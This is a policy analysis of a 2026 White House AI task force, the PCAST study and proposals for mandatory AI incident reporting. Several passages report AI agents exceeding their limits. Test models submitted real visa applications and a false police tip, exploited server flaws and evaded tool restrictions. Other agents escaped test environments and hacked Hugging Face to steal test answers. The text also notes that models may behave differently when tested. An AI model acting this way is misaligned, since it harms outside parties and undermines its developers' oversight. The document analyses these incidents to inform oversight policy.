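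**Model control and accountability.** PCAST would first have to find out how the models in the summer's incidents left their test environments, how long the companies took to notice, and whether they could have stopped the models sooner. It would also have to judge how far to trust safety tests, since models may behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. Accountability is partly a legal matter. If an agent breaks into a stranger's computers without being told to, the developer, the customer running the agent, or the victim could bear the cost.

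Nguyen expects civil society groups to raise child safety and violations of privacy by AI agents, neither of which is on the study's announced list. He also thinks companies would measure whether AI can develop itself automatically. That isn't listed either, but PCAST could choose to examine it under "model control".

### Who sits on PCAST

Trump named the council's first 13 members in March 2026. Particle.news' *Trump Names 13 Tech Leaders to PCAST to Advise on AI* reported that the White House planned to appoint more people, up to a limit of 24. Several of the 13 have a large financial interest in AI:

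| Member | Interest in AI |
|---|---|
| Mark Zuckerberg | Runs Meta, which develops frontier models |
| Sergey Brin | Co-founded Google and owns a large stake in its parent company |
| Jensen Huang | Co-founded Nvidia, the leading seller of AI chips |
| Lisa Su | Runs AMD, which competes with Nvidia |
| Larry Ellison | Co-founded Oracle, which rents computing power to AI companies |
| Marc Andreessen | Co-founded a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies |

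Zuckerberg and Huang also signed the accord. Kupor, a vice chair of the task force, used to be a senior partner at Andreessen's firm.

These members could lose money if the study led to strict rules, or gain if it led to rules that their smaller competitors couldn't afford to follow, which is the capture that the charter is supposed to prevent. Since nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic was among the first 13 members, competitors could be judging how well those companies control their models. Some members also have political ties to Trump. Andreessen has donated to groups that support him, and Meta, Google and Huang helped pay for his White House ballroom.

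Sacks's role may matter more than any of this, because the person who leads a study usually has a strong influence on its questions and summary. In September he said fear of AI was overblown, telling CBS News, "I think this is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). He could change his mind, and a worrying report from him would be unusually persuasive, but critics would find a reassuring one easy to dismiss.

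There is still a good case for asking the council. Its members run companies that have seen unreleased models, know what safety measures cost, and could get their engineers to answer questions that outsiders can't. Industry leaders have also served on PCAST before. Eric Schmidt served on Barack Obama's council while he ran Google, and Su served on Biden's. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the current council promised members from industry, academia and government, and "evidence-based recommendations".

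But the balance has changed since the Biden administration, when two of the three co-chairs were university scientists, Frances Arnold of Caltech and Maria Zuber of MIT. Trump's first 13 appointees included the physicist John Martinis, but nobody known mainly for work on biosecurity or AI safety. The White House could improve matters by having independent specialists draft those parts and publishing the evidence behind them.

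Conflict-of-interest law probably won't force it to. Federal law bars officials, including many part-time advisers, from working on certain matters that affect their own finances. But it mainly covers matters focused on particular companies or a well-defined group of them, so it may not apply to a general report on AI's risks. The government can also grant an adviser a waiver if it decides it needs the person's expertise enough.

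### What the report can lead to

The task force's recommendations go to Trump and have no effect until he or someone else acts on them. He could turn them into orders to agencies, send Congress a bill, or ignore them. Members who run agencies can also act on their own conclusions without waiting for Trump. Ferguson, for example, could propose that the FTC issue guidance on AI agents.

Nguyen expects the task force to encourage the companies to form a self-regulatory organization, a private body that writes rules for its own industry. Clayton knows this kind of organization well, because as SEC chairman he oversaw the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which writes rules for stockbrokers and can fine or expel them. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join, and the SEC reviews the rules. Without new legislation, an AI organization would have neither mandatory membership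 nor government review of its rules, so a company could leave when it disliked a rule. Nguyen therefore thinks the task force will consider whether the government needs new powers over such a body, by executive action or by law. He would also open the organization to public-interest groups and to companies that use frontier models in finance and health care, so that the labs could not write the rules alone.

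No known rule requires the task force to publish its report, and the Freedom of Information Act probably wouldn't do much to force its release. In 1993 a federal appeals court ruled that a Reagan-era task force of senior officials, led by the vice president, was not an "agency" under the act because it only advised the president. The decision to publish is therefore up to Clayton and the White House. Clayton has said he wants the government to classify less, so he may well release a public version.

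The PCAST study is more likely to become public. The Federal Advisory Committee Act opens the council's meetings to the public and generally requires it to make its reports available, with exceptions for classified and other protected material. PCAST's *Meeting Minutes* (2024) show that under Biden, the council used a public livestream to discuss a report on AI in scientific research and consider whether to approve it. A smaller group can draft a report in private before the council meets.

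The same act requires the president or his delegate to tell Congress, within a year of receiving a public PCAST report, what he proposes to do about its recommendations or why he will not act on them. This requirement does not apply to the task force's own report.

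## October 2026: the Anthropic incident and the plan for labs to report incidents

The task force handled its first case before it had a charter. On October 9, Anthropic told it about several incidents in which Claude models had misused websites, some belonging to government agencies. The task force responded by warning all AI companies to report such incidents immediately. Six days later, at its first official meeting, it assigned Emil Michael to design a reporting procedure.

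### Twenty visa applications

In May 2026, one of Anthropic's test models applied for a non-immigrant visa, the type that tourists and students need, through a public form on the State Department's website. Another 19 applications followed in August. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) cites a State Department official for these figures.

The applications seem to have come from a failed exercise. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) reports that Anthropic's practice environments did not load, and its agents then sent incomplete applications to the real site. This is the only account of the cause, but it fits Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, which describes cases of Claude submitting "a sensitive form on a real website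 when it should not have."

The task force said Anthropic had discovered the incidents in late September. Anthropic told the State Department on Thursday, October 8, and the task force the next day. So the company took between one and two and a half weeks to report the applications, and about four months to notice the one from May. The delay in noticing is more worrying, because most reporting deadlines start only when a company discovers the problem.

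Amodei signed the White House accord on September 29, around the time Anthropic found the applications. It is unclear whether he knew of them when he signed.

The applications did little harm. The State Department processed none of them, and the official said the model had not hacked or compromised the department's systems. An Anthropic model also sent Philadelphia's police a false homicide tip, which could have wasted detectives' time or cast suspicion on an innocent person. Political Wire's *AI Agents Tried to Fill Out Visa Forms* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that the company's agents also tried to access a range of government websites.

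Besides the visa forms, Anthropic described cases in which Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, got around a token or fee that restricted access to data, or used link-shortening services to evade the limits on its own web tool. The company said all of these incidents, including the forms, had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the break-ins it had disclosed in July and September. This seems right for the visa forms, but the server cases are harder to judge because Anthropic did not say whose servers they were.

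Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). That should prevent most repeats of the visa incident, but tests on an imitation of the web may reveal less about how a model behaves on the real one.

### The task force's warning

The task force's leaders called the incidents "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems". They told Anthropic to be fully open with the affected organizations and the public, and to help anyone its models had harmed.

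They then said that all companies in the industry had to disclose incidents involving their models immediately, repair any harm, cooperate with federal and state law enforcement, and add safeguards against a repeat. "Delayed notification" was among the failures that "will not be tolerated". The statement did not directly accuse Anthropic of waiting too long, but clearly implied it.

The statement said the process was "not optional", but it was legally optional, and the task force's leaders cited no statute that made it mandatory. They mentioned a "memorandum of understanding" with the frontier labs, presumably the accord, which has no known clause about reporting incidents to the government. Curi and colleagues noted that the statement also didn't make clear how the administration would enforce the process or what the penalties would be. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026)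 called it the task force's first "action", with the quotation marks in the original.

"Fraudulent" is also a questionable word for what happened, because fraud normally requires someone who means to deceive, and there is no sign that anyone at Anthropic wanted to apply for 20 visas.

The demand for full public transparency was also difficult to meet. Anthropic confirmed that some cases involved federal, state and local agencies, and said it had notified each one. But it did not name the organizations, partly because that could expose weaknesses in their systems and partly because they had asked it not to. The public learned which agencies had received the visa applications and the homicide tip mostly from officials there who spoke to reporters.

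### Michael's assignment

The early-warning protocol is meant to replace such improvised disclosures with a standard procedure. According to Reuters, the White House told Michael to review and develop ways for labs to give the government "early warnings and systemized notifications" of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other issues. A jailbreak is a prompt or other trick that gets around a model's safeguards. "Breaches" and "hacks" could mean attacks on a lab or by its models, and a useful protocol would cover both.

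The October announcement included no draft of the protocol and no separate deadline for it. Michael does not appear to have published a draft in the following weeks, and no company seems to have responded publicly in detail to the plan. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a set of policy proposals from October, comes closest. It calls for common transparency and accountability rules for frontier labs, and for better incident response based on lessons from the Hugging Face hack, but it addresses cybersecurity policy in general rather than Michael's plan.

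Proposals for a federal reporting system predate the task force. In *Message Incoming* (2024), Croxton, Robusto and colleagues proposed that Congress create a voluntary national hub where labs and whistleblowers could report AI failures. *AIs’ threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) argued for a legal duty to report, but only for systems already released to the public. That duty would probably not have covered the visa applications and most of the summer's break-ins, which happened during the companies' own tests.

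### The reporting laws that already exist

No federal law clearly requires a company to report that its model has escaped from a test, as Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, point out. Some states and the European Union do have reporting rules for frontier models:

| Rule | In force | What a company must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
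| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Essentially the same | 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Essentially the same | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | "Serious incidents" | "Without undue delay" |

These deadlines are fairly short, but the laws cover few incidents. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, examined the definition that the three states share. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to a catastrophe that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage.

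The remaining category doesn't require harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer to evade the developer's controls or monitoring, but only if the developer wasn't testing for that behavior and the incident shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena doubted that even the Hugging Face hack met all these conditions. OpenAI's agents had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw, then broken into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. But nobody was hurt, and public reports did not show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

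The visa applications would fall well outside the definition. Of the incidents Anthropic disclosed that day, the use of link shorteners comes closest to meeting it, because the model was getting around a limit its developer had set. But it would be hard to argue that this made a catastrophe much more likely.

California's law applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It lets the state's Office of Emergency Services accept a federal reporting standard in place of the state's own rules if the standard is about as strict, and a federal guidance document can qualify. A company that chose to follow the federal standard and then failed to meet it would be violating California law. So if Michael writes a strict enough protocol, California could give it legal force, even though the administration has opposed the state's AI rules.

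The EU's rule applies to general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which it presumes for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Non-binding guidance from the European Commission also counts serious cybersecurity breaches. Companies that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed to file a first report within two days for a serious disruption of infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other harms.

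Even so, it is unclear what companies have to report in Europe. OpenAI told the Commission's AI Office about the Hugging Face hack, though Fischer and Presta think it may not have had to. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, by the legal research group LawAI, found that OpenAI did not report another incident that May, involving the software site RubyGems. The group thinks legal uncertainty may be part of the reason.

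### What should count as an incident

In its October statement, the task force demanded that labs disclose "incidents involving their models", a phrase so broad that it could cover a chatbot's minor factual error. The state laws are too narrow, because they require reports mainly after disasters that the government would hear about anyway.

Arnold and Llerena suggest a better test, which is whether the information is likely to change what the government or the public understands about the risks. Unexpected behavior, signs of advanced hacking or biological abilities, and failures of a lab's safety or security would all qualify, even if nobody was hurt. They would also cover models a company uses only internally, since these are often more capable than its public models and may run with fewer safeguards.

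The visa applications would count under this test because they were unexpected, they showed that a test model could reach a live government site, and the failure continued for at least three months. Twenty forms are trivial, but the same failure could be serious if the model were doing a more dangerous task.

Jailbreaks need a higher reporting threshold. Users often trick chatbots into breaking minor rules, and a lab that reported every case would send the government more reports than it could review. The protocol could limit reports to methods that reliably defeat safeguards against serious harm, such as the safeguards that stop a model from helping with a biological weapon.

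Specifying what a report must contain would also help. According to Arnold and Llerena, existing laws require little more than a date and a short summary. After the Hugging Face hack, they wanted to know how secure the test environment had been, what instructions the agents had received, how long OpenAI took to notice the breach, and whether it had seen similar behavior before.

Companies don't always answer such questions voluntarily. In a follow-up letter, the office of Rep. Casar, a Texas Democrat, complained that Anthropic had not fully answered questions about its earlier incidents. One question was whether the three incidents Anthropic found in a review of 141,006 test runs were the only ones. Anthropic disclosed another in September. The company may have answered as well as it could at the time, but Casar had no way to check.

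### How soon to report, and to whom

Requiring labs to report "immediately" is reasonable for a first warning but not for a full explanation, because a company often needs weeks to work out what its model did. According to Fischer and Presta, an OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and OpenAI waited a month to tell the government. The company later apologized and said it should have shared preliminary findings before its internal investigation finished.

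Arnold and Llerena would let companies send a short notice first and the details later if rapid reporting would interfere with fixing the problem. They think many incidents, including ones like the Hugging Face hack, may not need an urgent report to the government. The technical analysis probably isn't urgent, but victims need to hear quickly. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an autonomous agent had attacked it, and OpenAI did not publicly identify its own models as the attackers until July 21. A company that believes a criminal or a foreign government is inside its network may respond very differently from one that knows it was hit by a runaway test.

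In the visa case, a good protocol would have had Anthropic warn the State Department within a day or two of finding the applications. The company would have missed a 72-hour limit like New York's, but it probably would have met California's 15-day limit.

When OpenAI finally reported the Medicare breach, it emailed a general public inbox. A protocol could easily fix this by giving labs a contact who answers at any hour and can find the right official. That contact would have referred Anthropic to the State Department about the visa forms and to the Philadelphia police about the tip.

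Deciding who should receive the reports permanently is harder. The task force may not exist after its 120 days. CAISSI, the Commerce Department's testing center, understands frontier models but is very small. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, is used to warning companies about software flaws but has less expertise in why a model ignored its instructions. It would make sense for one agency to receive every report and pass it to the others. Michael's own department, the Pentagon, would be a more awkward recipient because many labs want to sell to it and might not want a customer to see their failures first.

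Other labs should hear about some incidents too. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, argues that the recent failures came from faulty test environments, which years-old cybersecurity standards could have prevented. The visa case supports this view if Cross is right about the cause. A short warning that agents may turn to the live internet when a practice site fails would let other companies check their own tests and would not reveal any of Anthropic's secrets.

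### What should stay confidential

Companies worry that reports will expose their trade secrets, and victims worry that the reports will reveal how to break in again. The protocol could keep the full report confidential and publish a shorter version once the victim has fixed the flaw. In the visa case, the public version could have named the State Department and given the number of applications without any risk, since the form was open to anyone.

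It is much less clear that the government should be able to keep whole incidents secret. Outside experts did a lot of the useful analysis of the Hugging Face hack, and Arnold and Llerena note that some of the best questions came from staff at OpenAI and its competitors. This would not happen if reports went only to officials with security clearances. California's system is a partial compromise. Its emergency office keeps individual reports out of public records but must publish anonymized summaries every year.

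### Penalties and candor

The main objection to voluntary reporting is that companies have the most reason to stay quiet about their worst incidents. OpenAI's month of silence toward Australia is some evidence for this. Google also waited nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and did so only when the Wall Street Journal asked for comment. At a policy event on the break-ins, Arnold said that voluntary reports "have proven insufficient" and called for mandatory ones, according to LawAI, where he works.

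The counterargument is that companies will be less candid if reporting gets them punished. Anthropic's experience is weak evidence for this. It came forward about the visa forms, received a public scolding the same day, and got an FTC subpoena five days later, but the FTC was already investigating and subpoenaed OpenAI too. *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be 'Targeted' Under Trump* (Rahman, 2026) reports that when Anthropic warned investors that the government might target it, the company blamed its public positions on AI policy, not its disclosures.

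After OpenAI reported the Hugging Face hack to the European AI Office, the office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Reporting the hack may have caused OpenAI more trouble than staying silent would have, although the hack was so public that the office would probably have looked into it anyway.

Arnold and Llerena accept that voluntary reporting penalizes candor, because the companies that share the most attract the most scrutiny. They see this as a reason to make reporting mandatory, so that a company no longer looks worse than its rivals just because it was more honest.

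This is persuasive as long as the law fines companies for hiding incidents, which encourages them to report, and not for the incidents themselves. Fining a company for an incident based on its own report would encourage it not to look for problems. Anthropic found the visa applications months later, presumably by going back through old records, and a company that feared punishment for what it found might not have looked.

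American aviation treats serious accidents and smaller mistakes differently. Airlines must report accidents to federal investigators immediately. If pilots send NASA a confidential report of a lesser violation within ten days, the aviation regulator generally won't fine them or suspend their licenses for an unintentional mistake. Deliberate and criminal acts get no protection. Congress took a similar approach to cyberattacks on critical infrastructure in a 2022 law, which provides for a 72-hour reporting deadline but bars the government from basing an enforcement action solely on a company's report.

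The task force cannot offer companies the same bargain. Without a law from Congress, it cannot fine a lab for staying silent. It also cannot promise much protection to labs that report. Clayton has left wrongdoing to the FTC and the Justice Department, and FTC chairman Ferguson helps lead the task force, so a lab that reports to the task force is also reporting to an official who might sue it. Ferguson could promise to go easier on companies that come forward, but his promise would not bind state attorneys general or private victims.

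Michael has one way to make reporting compulsory for some labs without new legislation. Defense contractors already have to report certain cyber incidents to the Pentagon within 72 hours. He could push for a similar clause on AI incidents in the Pentagon's contracts with labs. The clause would be legally binding, but it would not cover a lab that turned down Pentagon work.

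## Competitiveness, jobs, infrastructure and public consultation

Michael designs the reporting procedure, and Scott Kupor, another vice chair of the task force, leads its work on protecting critical infrastructure such as power grids and banks. Kupor is wary of new AI laws, mainly because he expects them to go out of date and wants the United States to stay ahead of China.

### From venture capital to the civil service

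The Senate confirmed Kupor as director of the Office of Personnel Management in July 2025. He had previously spent about 16 years at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, where he was the first employee and later managing partner.

The task force includes a personnel director, Kupor, whose office could help with one of the government's main problems, a lack of people who understand AI. The office sets federal hiring rules and can let agencies skip parts of the usual process when hiring for scarce skills. In December 2025 Kupor launched the US Tech Force, a program to bring about 1,000 technologists into government for two years each. OpenAI, Google and Nvidia were among its corporate partners.

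The objection to Kupor's background is that his old firm, Andreessen Horowitz, has a lot at stake in AI policy. It has invested in OpenAI and xAI. In August 2025, the firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a new political group, Leading the Future, with more than $100 million to help candidates who favor light regulation of AI. Kupor no longer works there, but years of funding startups may have made him quicker to notice the harm from a delay than from an accident.

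A defender could reply that venture capitalists know that expensive rules can shut small companies out of a market, which is one of the dangers in the task force's charter. This is a good argument against costly licensing but a weaker one against requiring companies to report break-ins, which even a small lab could afford.

### What oversight Kupor accepts

In an interview with Curi two days after Trump announced the task force, Kupor denied that the administration was neglecting AI and argued that rigid legislation could become obsolete almost immediately. He favored outside audits and reports to company boards instead.

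Kupor is right that details in AI laws can age quickly. A more efficient model, for example, could fall below the computing threshold in California's SB 53 and be just as dangerous as models above it. But the same law requires a state agency to recommend updates to its definitions every year. Congress could also write a general duty into law, such as reporting serious incidents, and let an agency revise the details. His argument is therefore much stronger against fixed technical thresholds than against legislation in general.

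He also told Curi that officials had to "demonstrate to the American people that this is good" while taking their anxieties seriously. That aim suits promoting a technology better than it suits investigating its risks, because some of the people the task force consults will think that parts of the technology are not good.

### The competitiveness argument

"We need to win," Kupor told Curi, adding that there was "no daylight" between Trump and anyone else on this. He said Trump had instructed the task force not to let innovation get stuck, and to keep America ahead while finding a safe way forward.

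In June, Sacks put America's lead over China in AI at only six to nine months and warned that the country could lose it through overregulation (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*).

If Sacks is right about the size of the lead, the 90-day government review in the May draft of Trump's cybersecurity order would equal roughly a third to a half of it. The 30 days in the version Trump signed would equal roughly a ninth to a sixth.

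These estimates are probably too high, because a lab can keep training its next model while officials examine the last one. If every release waited 30 days, the public would get each American model 30 days later, but the delays would not add up from one model to the next. A pause in training would set labs back much more, while requiring them to report incidents within three days would barely slow them.

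The competitiveness argument is strongest against a training slowdown that applies only to American labs. It is weak against audits or incident reports, and some safety measures would help America keep its lead. For instance, an auditor might find that a lab's security is too weak to stop Chinese hackers from stealing its best model.

China also regulates its own AI companies. Since August 2023, it has required many companies that offer AI chatbots to the Chinese public to pass a security assessment and register with the government. These rules mostly concern political content, so they are a poor model for safety policy. But Chinese labs have stayed close behind American ones while following them, which is some evidence that a country can impose mandatory rules without losing the AI race.

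Trump has not always treated the AI race with China as a reason to reject controls. In July, after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, he said the administration was weighing AI controls but had to balance them against staying ahead of China (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Trump weighs tighter AI controls but warns against falling behind China*). On the day of the accord, Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

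Outside the government, Frances Townsend, George W. Bush's former homeland security adviser, wrote in early December that the task force had a chance to strengthen national security. RealClearPolitics (2026) headlined her essay *White House's New SI Force Should Be Used To Win*.

### Protecting infrastructure

The federal government counts 16 sectors as critical infrastructure, and each has a lead agency. The Energy Department is responsible for power, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for water and the Treasury for banks. Kupor's office does not lead any of the sectors, so his committee will depend heavily on other agencies for expertise. He is the only official listed for the committee in the task force's October assignments.

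Kupor told Curi that he would first seek input from the energy, manufacturing, security and financial services industries. He did not mention water or hospitals, which may need the most help. The country has about 50,000 community water systems, many with only a few staff. They face no cybersecurity requirements as strict as those for large power companies, which must follow standards that an industry body writes and a federal regulator approves.

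His committee has to consider both attacks that use AI and failures of the AI that infrastructure companies install. On September 29, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross described plans to use AI to defend critical infrastructure, but urged chief executives to monitor the AI agents working there (Starks, 2026, *US is looking to weave AI into critical infrastructure for cybersecurity*). An agent that repairs software flaws could protect a water plant from hackers, but it could also shut down a pump by installing an update that the old equipment cannot run.

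For banks, Kupor can build on work that began before the task force. In December 2025 Bessent announced a series of roundtables through the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of regulators that he chairs. The U.S. Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation Series* brings together financial institutions, technology firms, regulators and other experts to discuss topics including cybersecurity, financial stability and the most valuable uses of AI. Since Bessent sits on the task force, he could pass on what the banks have told him.

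Companies in other sectors may be harder to persuade to talk openly about their weak points. The Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council let operators and officials discuss threats without following the open-meeting rules for federal advisory committees. The Department of Homeland Security abolished it in March 2025 and later began work on a replacement. Kupor needs a similar protected channel, because no utility will want to describe an unrepaired flaw at a public meeting.

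It is unclear how much the committee had finished by early December. Its findings should feed into the report due in February 2027.

### What the government can learn about jobs

The task force's assignments also cover AI's effect on workers and the economy, with reports going to the Labor Department. The subject is close to Kupor's main job, though the Labor Department has more of the relevant data and has worked on the question longer. Trump had already told the department to set up a research hub on AI and work in his July 2025 Action Plan.

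The government has plenty of data on jobs but little on why they disappear. The Labor Department's monthly figures show how many people work in each industry. The Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they use AI. Neither source can show whether a company that cut 50 jobs did so because of AI, falling sales or a merger. A company may also blame AI for layoffs because that sounds better to investors than weak demand.

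Researchers have tried to avoid this problem by comparing occupations. In August 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson and two Stanford colleagues used payroll records to show that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen 13% relative to less exposed jobs. Two months later, researchers at Yale and the Brookings Institution looked at the whole labor market and found no clear disruption since the release of ChatGPT. Both findings could be right, since a drop in hiring among young programmers would barely affect national totals. Because AI changes quickly, the task force would need newer figures.

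Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Mark Warner, the Virginia Democrat behind one of September's AI safety bills, proposed a more direct approach in November 2025. Their bill would make large companies and federal agencies report to the Labor Department every quarter on jobs they had cut, added or left unfilled because of AI. These reports would help, although each company would have to judge which changes were due to AI. The task force cannot require such reports from companies, but it could recommend the bill.

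Kupor could start with the government's own workforce, for which his office keeps detailed records, but the effect of AI would be hard to isolate even there. The government shed around 300,000 workers in 2025, mostly because the administration wanted a smaller civil service. If an agency now does the same work with fewer people and a chatbot, it may have replaced staff with AI or bought the chatbot because staff had already left.

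### The promise to consult

In his October 4 post, Trump named five kinds of group for the task force to deal with: consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, critical infrastructure providers and AI companies. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* and Stan both describe its job as coordinating the federal government's engagement with these groups.

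That is weaker than a duty to consult. A task force can coordinate engagement by deciding which agency answers a letter, without asking the sender for advice. Nobody could sue if it ignored one of the groups, because a social media post creates no legal rights. An agency writing a binding regulation generally has to publish a draft, accept comments from anyone and respond to the important ones, and a court can strike down the regulation if it doesn't. The task force writes no regulations, so these rules do not apply to it.

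The list also omits labor unions, although the task force is supposed to study jobs. The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, had published a "workers first" agenda on AI in October 2025. State governments are missing too, although several have their own AI laws. The task force could count unions as public interest groups and consult states anyway, but neither can cite Trump's post as grounds for a meeting.

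### What the groups had been asking for

In the September 16 letter to Senate leaders, many consumer and public interest groups had asked for binding safety standards and audits. But such groups do not always want more government control of AI. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, for example, opposed the FTC's draft policy on AI outputs.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, helped organize a "People's AI Action Plan" in July 2025 as an alternative to Trump's. Its co-executive director, Amba Kak, was still making her case in Washington in 2026. *AI Governance Reaches Crisis Point Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that she joined a September 11 panel at Johns Hopkins University on what AI governance required.

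In May 2025, well before the task force existed, two evangelical pastors, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, wrote to Trump about AI. They urged him to support AI that cures diseases and solves practical problems, but not machines that are smarter than people and that nobody can control. They also suggested an advisory council to consider what AI should do as well as what it can do. The task force's list includes religious organizations, which goes a small way toward that but doesn't give them a seat.

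The wishes of infrastructure companies are harder to summarize because the sectors face different risks. Water utilities, for example, want federal rules but also want to write them. In 2023 their main trade group, the American Water Works Association, helped fight an EPA requirement that states check utilities' cybersecurity, and the agency withdrew it. The association has since supported a bill, reintroduced in 2025, to create an industry-led body that would draft cybersecurity requirements for the EPA to approve. Power companies already work under a similar system.

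AI companies wanted common national rules, and some also wanted permission to coordinate with each other. OpenAI's October proposals on transparency and accountability were closer to the consumer groups' position than to Kupor's, although the company's support for rules in principle may not extend to strict ones.

### Who has had access

The AI companies' access to the task force is by far the best documented. The Associated Press noted that Trump announced the task force the week after he hosted their executives at the White House. Attending did not require accepting his terms, since Stan reports that Microsoft and Amazon were there but declined to sign the accord. Kupor told Curi that the task force would stay in close touch with the companies. After its first official meeting, the task force promised to engage with outsiders throughout its work, and the announcement, which Gold obtained,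 listed frontier model developers first. On December 3 it agreed on deadlines with AI companies.

Contact with the other groups is harder to trace. Banks took part in the Treasury's roundtables, and Kupor planned to approach several other industries. Some religious organizations also had access to the administration. Liberty University, an evangelical school, advertised an *AI, Energy & Emerging Technologies Summit* at the Treasury for April 27, 2026, with Bessent as a featured speaker. But both the roundtables and the summit predate the task force, and the summit focused on keeping America the world's leader in technology rather than on religious people's fears about it.

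The task force may well have met privately with consumer advocates, public interest groups and religious leaders. It does not have to announce such meetings if it only asks each visitor for an individual opinion, because the rules for advisory committees generally apply only when the government wants advice from an outside group as a whole.

The task force has good reasons to meet AI companies more often than anyone else, because they know what their unreleased models can do and only they can fix them. But it may also recommend regulating these companies, and others suffer most of the harm when something goes wrong. A small water utility can describe what would happen if its pumps failed for two days, and a union can often tell whether an employer really replaced its workers with AI. If the task force hears about these problems mainly from AI companies, it will probably underestimate them.

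A written request for comments would be an easy way to hear from everyone else. The White House issued one for the Action Plan in early 2025, gave the public about five weeks to respond, and published the more than 10,000 responses it received. Many were repetitive, and officials were free to ignore them, but outsiders could compare what people had asked for with what the plan contained. In early December the task force still had about ten weeks before its report was due, enough time to do the same.

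## November and December 2026: enforcement, testing and the first deadlines

The task force spent October dividing up its work. In early November, the Justice Department set up its own AI task force. A report then said that the government's testing center was answering informally to the White House. On December 3, the six companies that had signed the White House accord agreed to dates for putting it into practice.

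### The Justice Department's unit

On November 5, the Justice Department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force to pursue people and companies that use AI to break the law. Despite its name, it is separate from the group Clayton leads. It is also separate from the department's AI Litigation Task Force, which Attorney General Pam Bondi created on January 9 in a memo to staff, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026). The litigation task force fights state AI laws so that companies can "be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation", according to the memo, as quoted in CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*.

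Dille (2026), in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*, reports that the new Justice Department unit coordinates the department's criminal and civil enforcement involving AI and is its main link to Clayton's task force. Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward and Associate Deputy Attorney General Stephen Weiss lead the unit. Published membership lists for Clayton's task force had left out the attorney general, so the unit gives Clayton a regular contact among the people who can bring charges.

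The unit targets foreign governments and the groups they sponsor, international criminal organizations, and individuals or companies that commit fraud or other crimes, according to J News Network's *Justice Department Launches Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Most of these would be misusing a model that somebody else built. But Weiss also wanted to "harden regular reporting" on AI risks and to make sure companies have "vigorous internal controls so that SI technology behaves as intended". These aims concern the labs' own conduct and sound a lot like the accord.

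Prosecutors can order a company to adopt controls only if it has broken a law, however sensible the controls would be. A criminal who uses a model to rob a bank's customers is an easy case, because fraud and hacking are crimes whatever the tool. An agent's escape from a test is much harder to prosecute, because hacking laws require intent.

Civil law may be more useful against a lab. Under the False Claims Act, the government can recover three times its losses from a contractor that knowingly lies to get paid. Since 2021, the Justice Department has used the act against contractors that misrepresented their cybersecurity. If a lab sold a model to an agency and falsely claimed that an outside auditor had checked its safeguards, the department could try to use the act against the lab too.

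The department did not name a defendant when it launched the unit or in its next announcement, on December 3. One month is too short a time to conclude much from this, because investigations of large companies often take years.

### Sharing cases with the FTC

The unit's work overlaps with that of Ferguson, who leads both the FTC and the White House task force's committee on law enforcement and responsibility. Attorney General Todd Blanche named Clayton, not Ferguson, as the department's partner, and the department and the FTC do not appear to have explained how they will divide AI cases.

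Existing law partly settles whether the FTC or the Justice Department would act. The FTC cannot bring criminal charges, so it must pass evidence of a crime to prosecutors. For most civil penalties, it must first offer the case to the Justice Department, which has 45 days to take it. The FTC can seek an injunction in court on its own. It would therefore probably be the first to act against a lab that broke a public promise, while the Justice Department would handle the case of an employee who deliberately used a model to hack a rival.

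Closer coordination would stop the agencies from duplicating each other's work or leaving a case that none of them pursues. It also increases the legal risk for companies that answer the FTC's October subpoenas, because the FTC may share documents with federal prosecutors who agree to keep them confidential. A lab's lawyers will consider that when deciding how much to volunteer.

### The testing center's second boss

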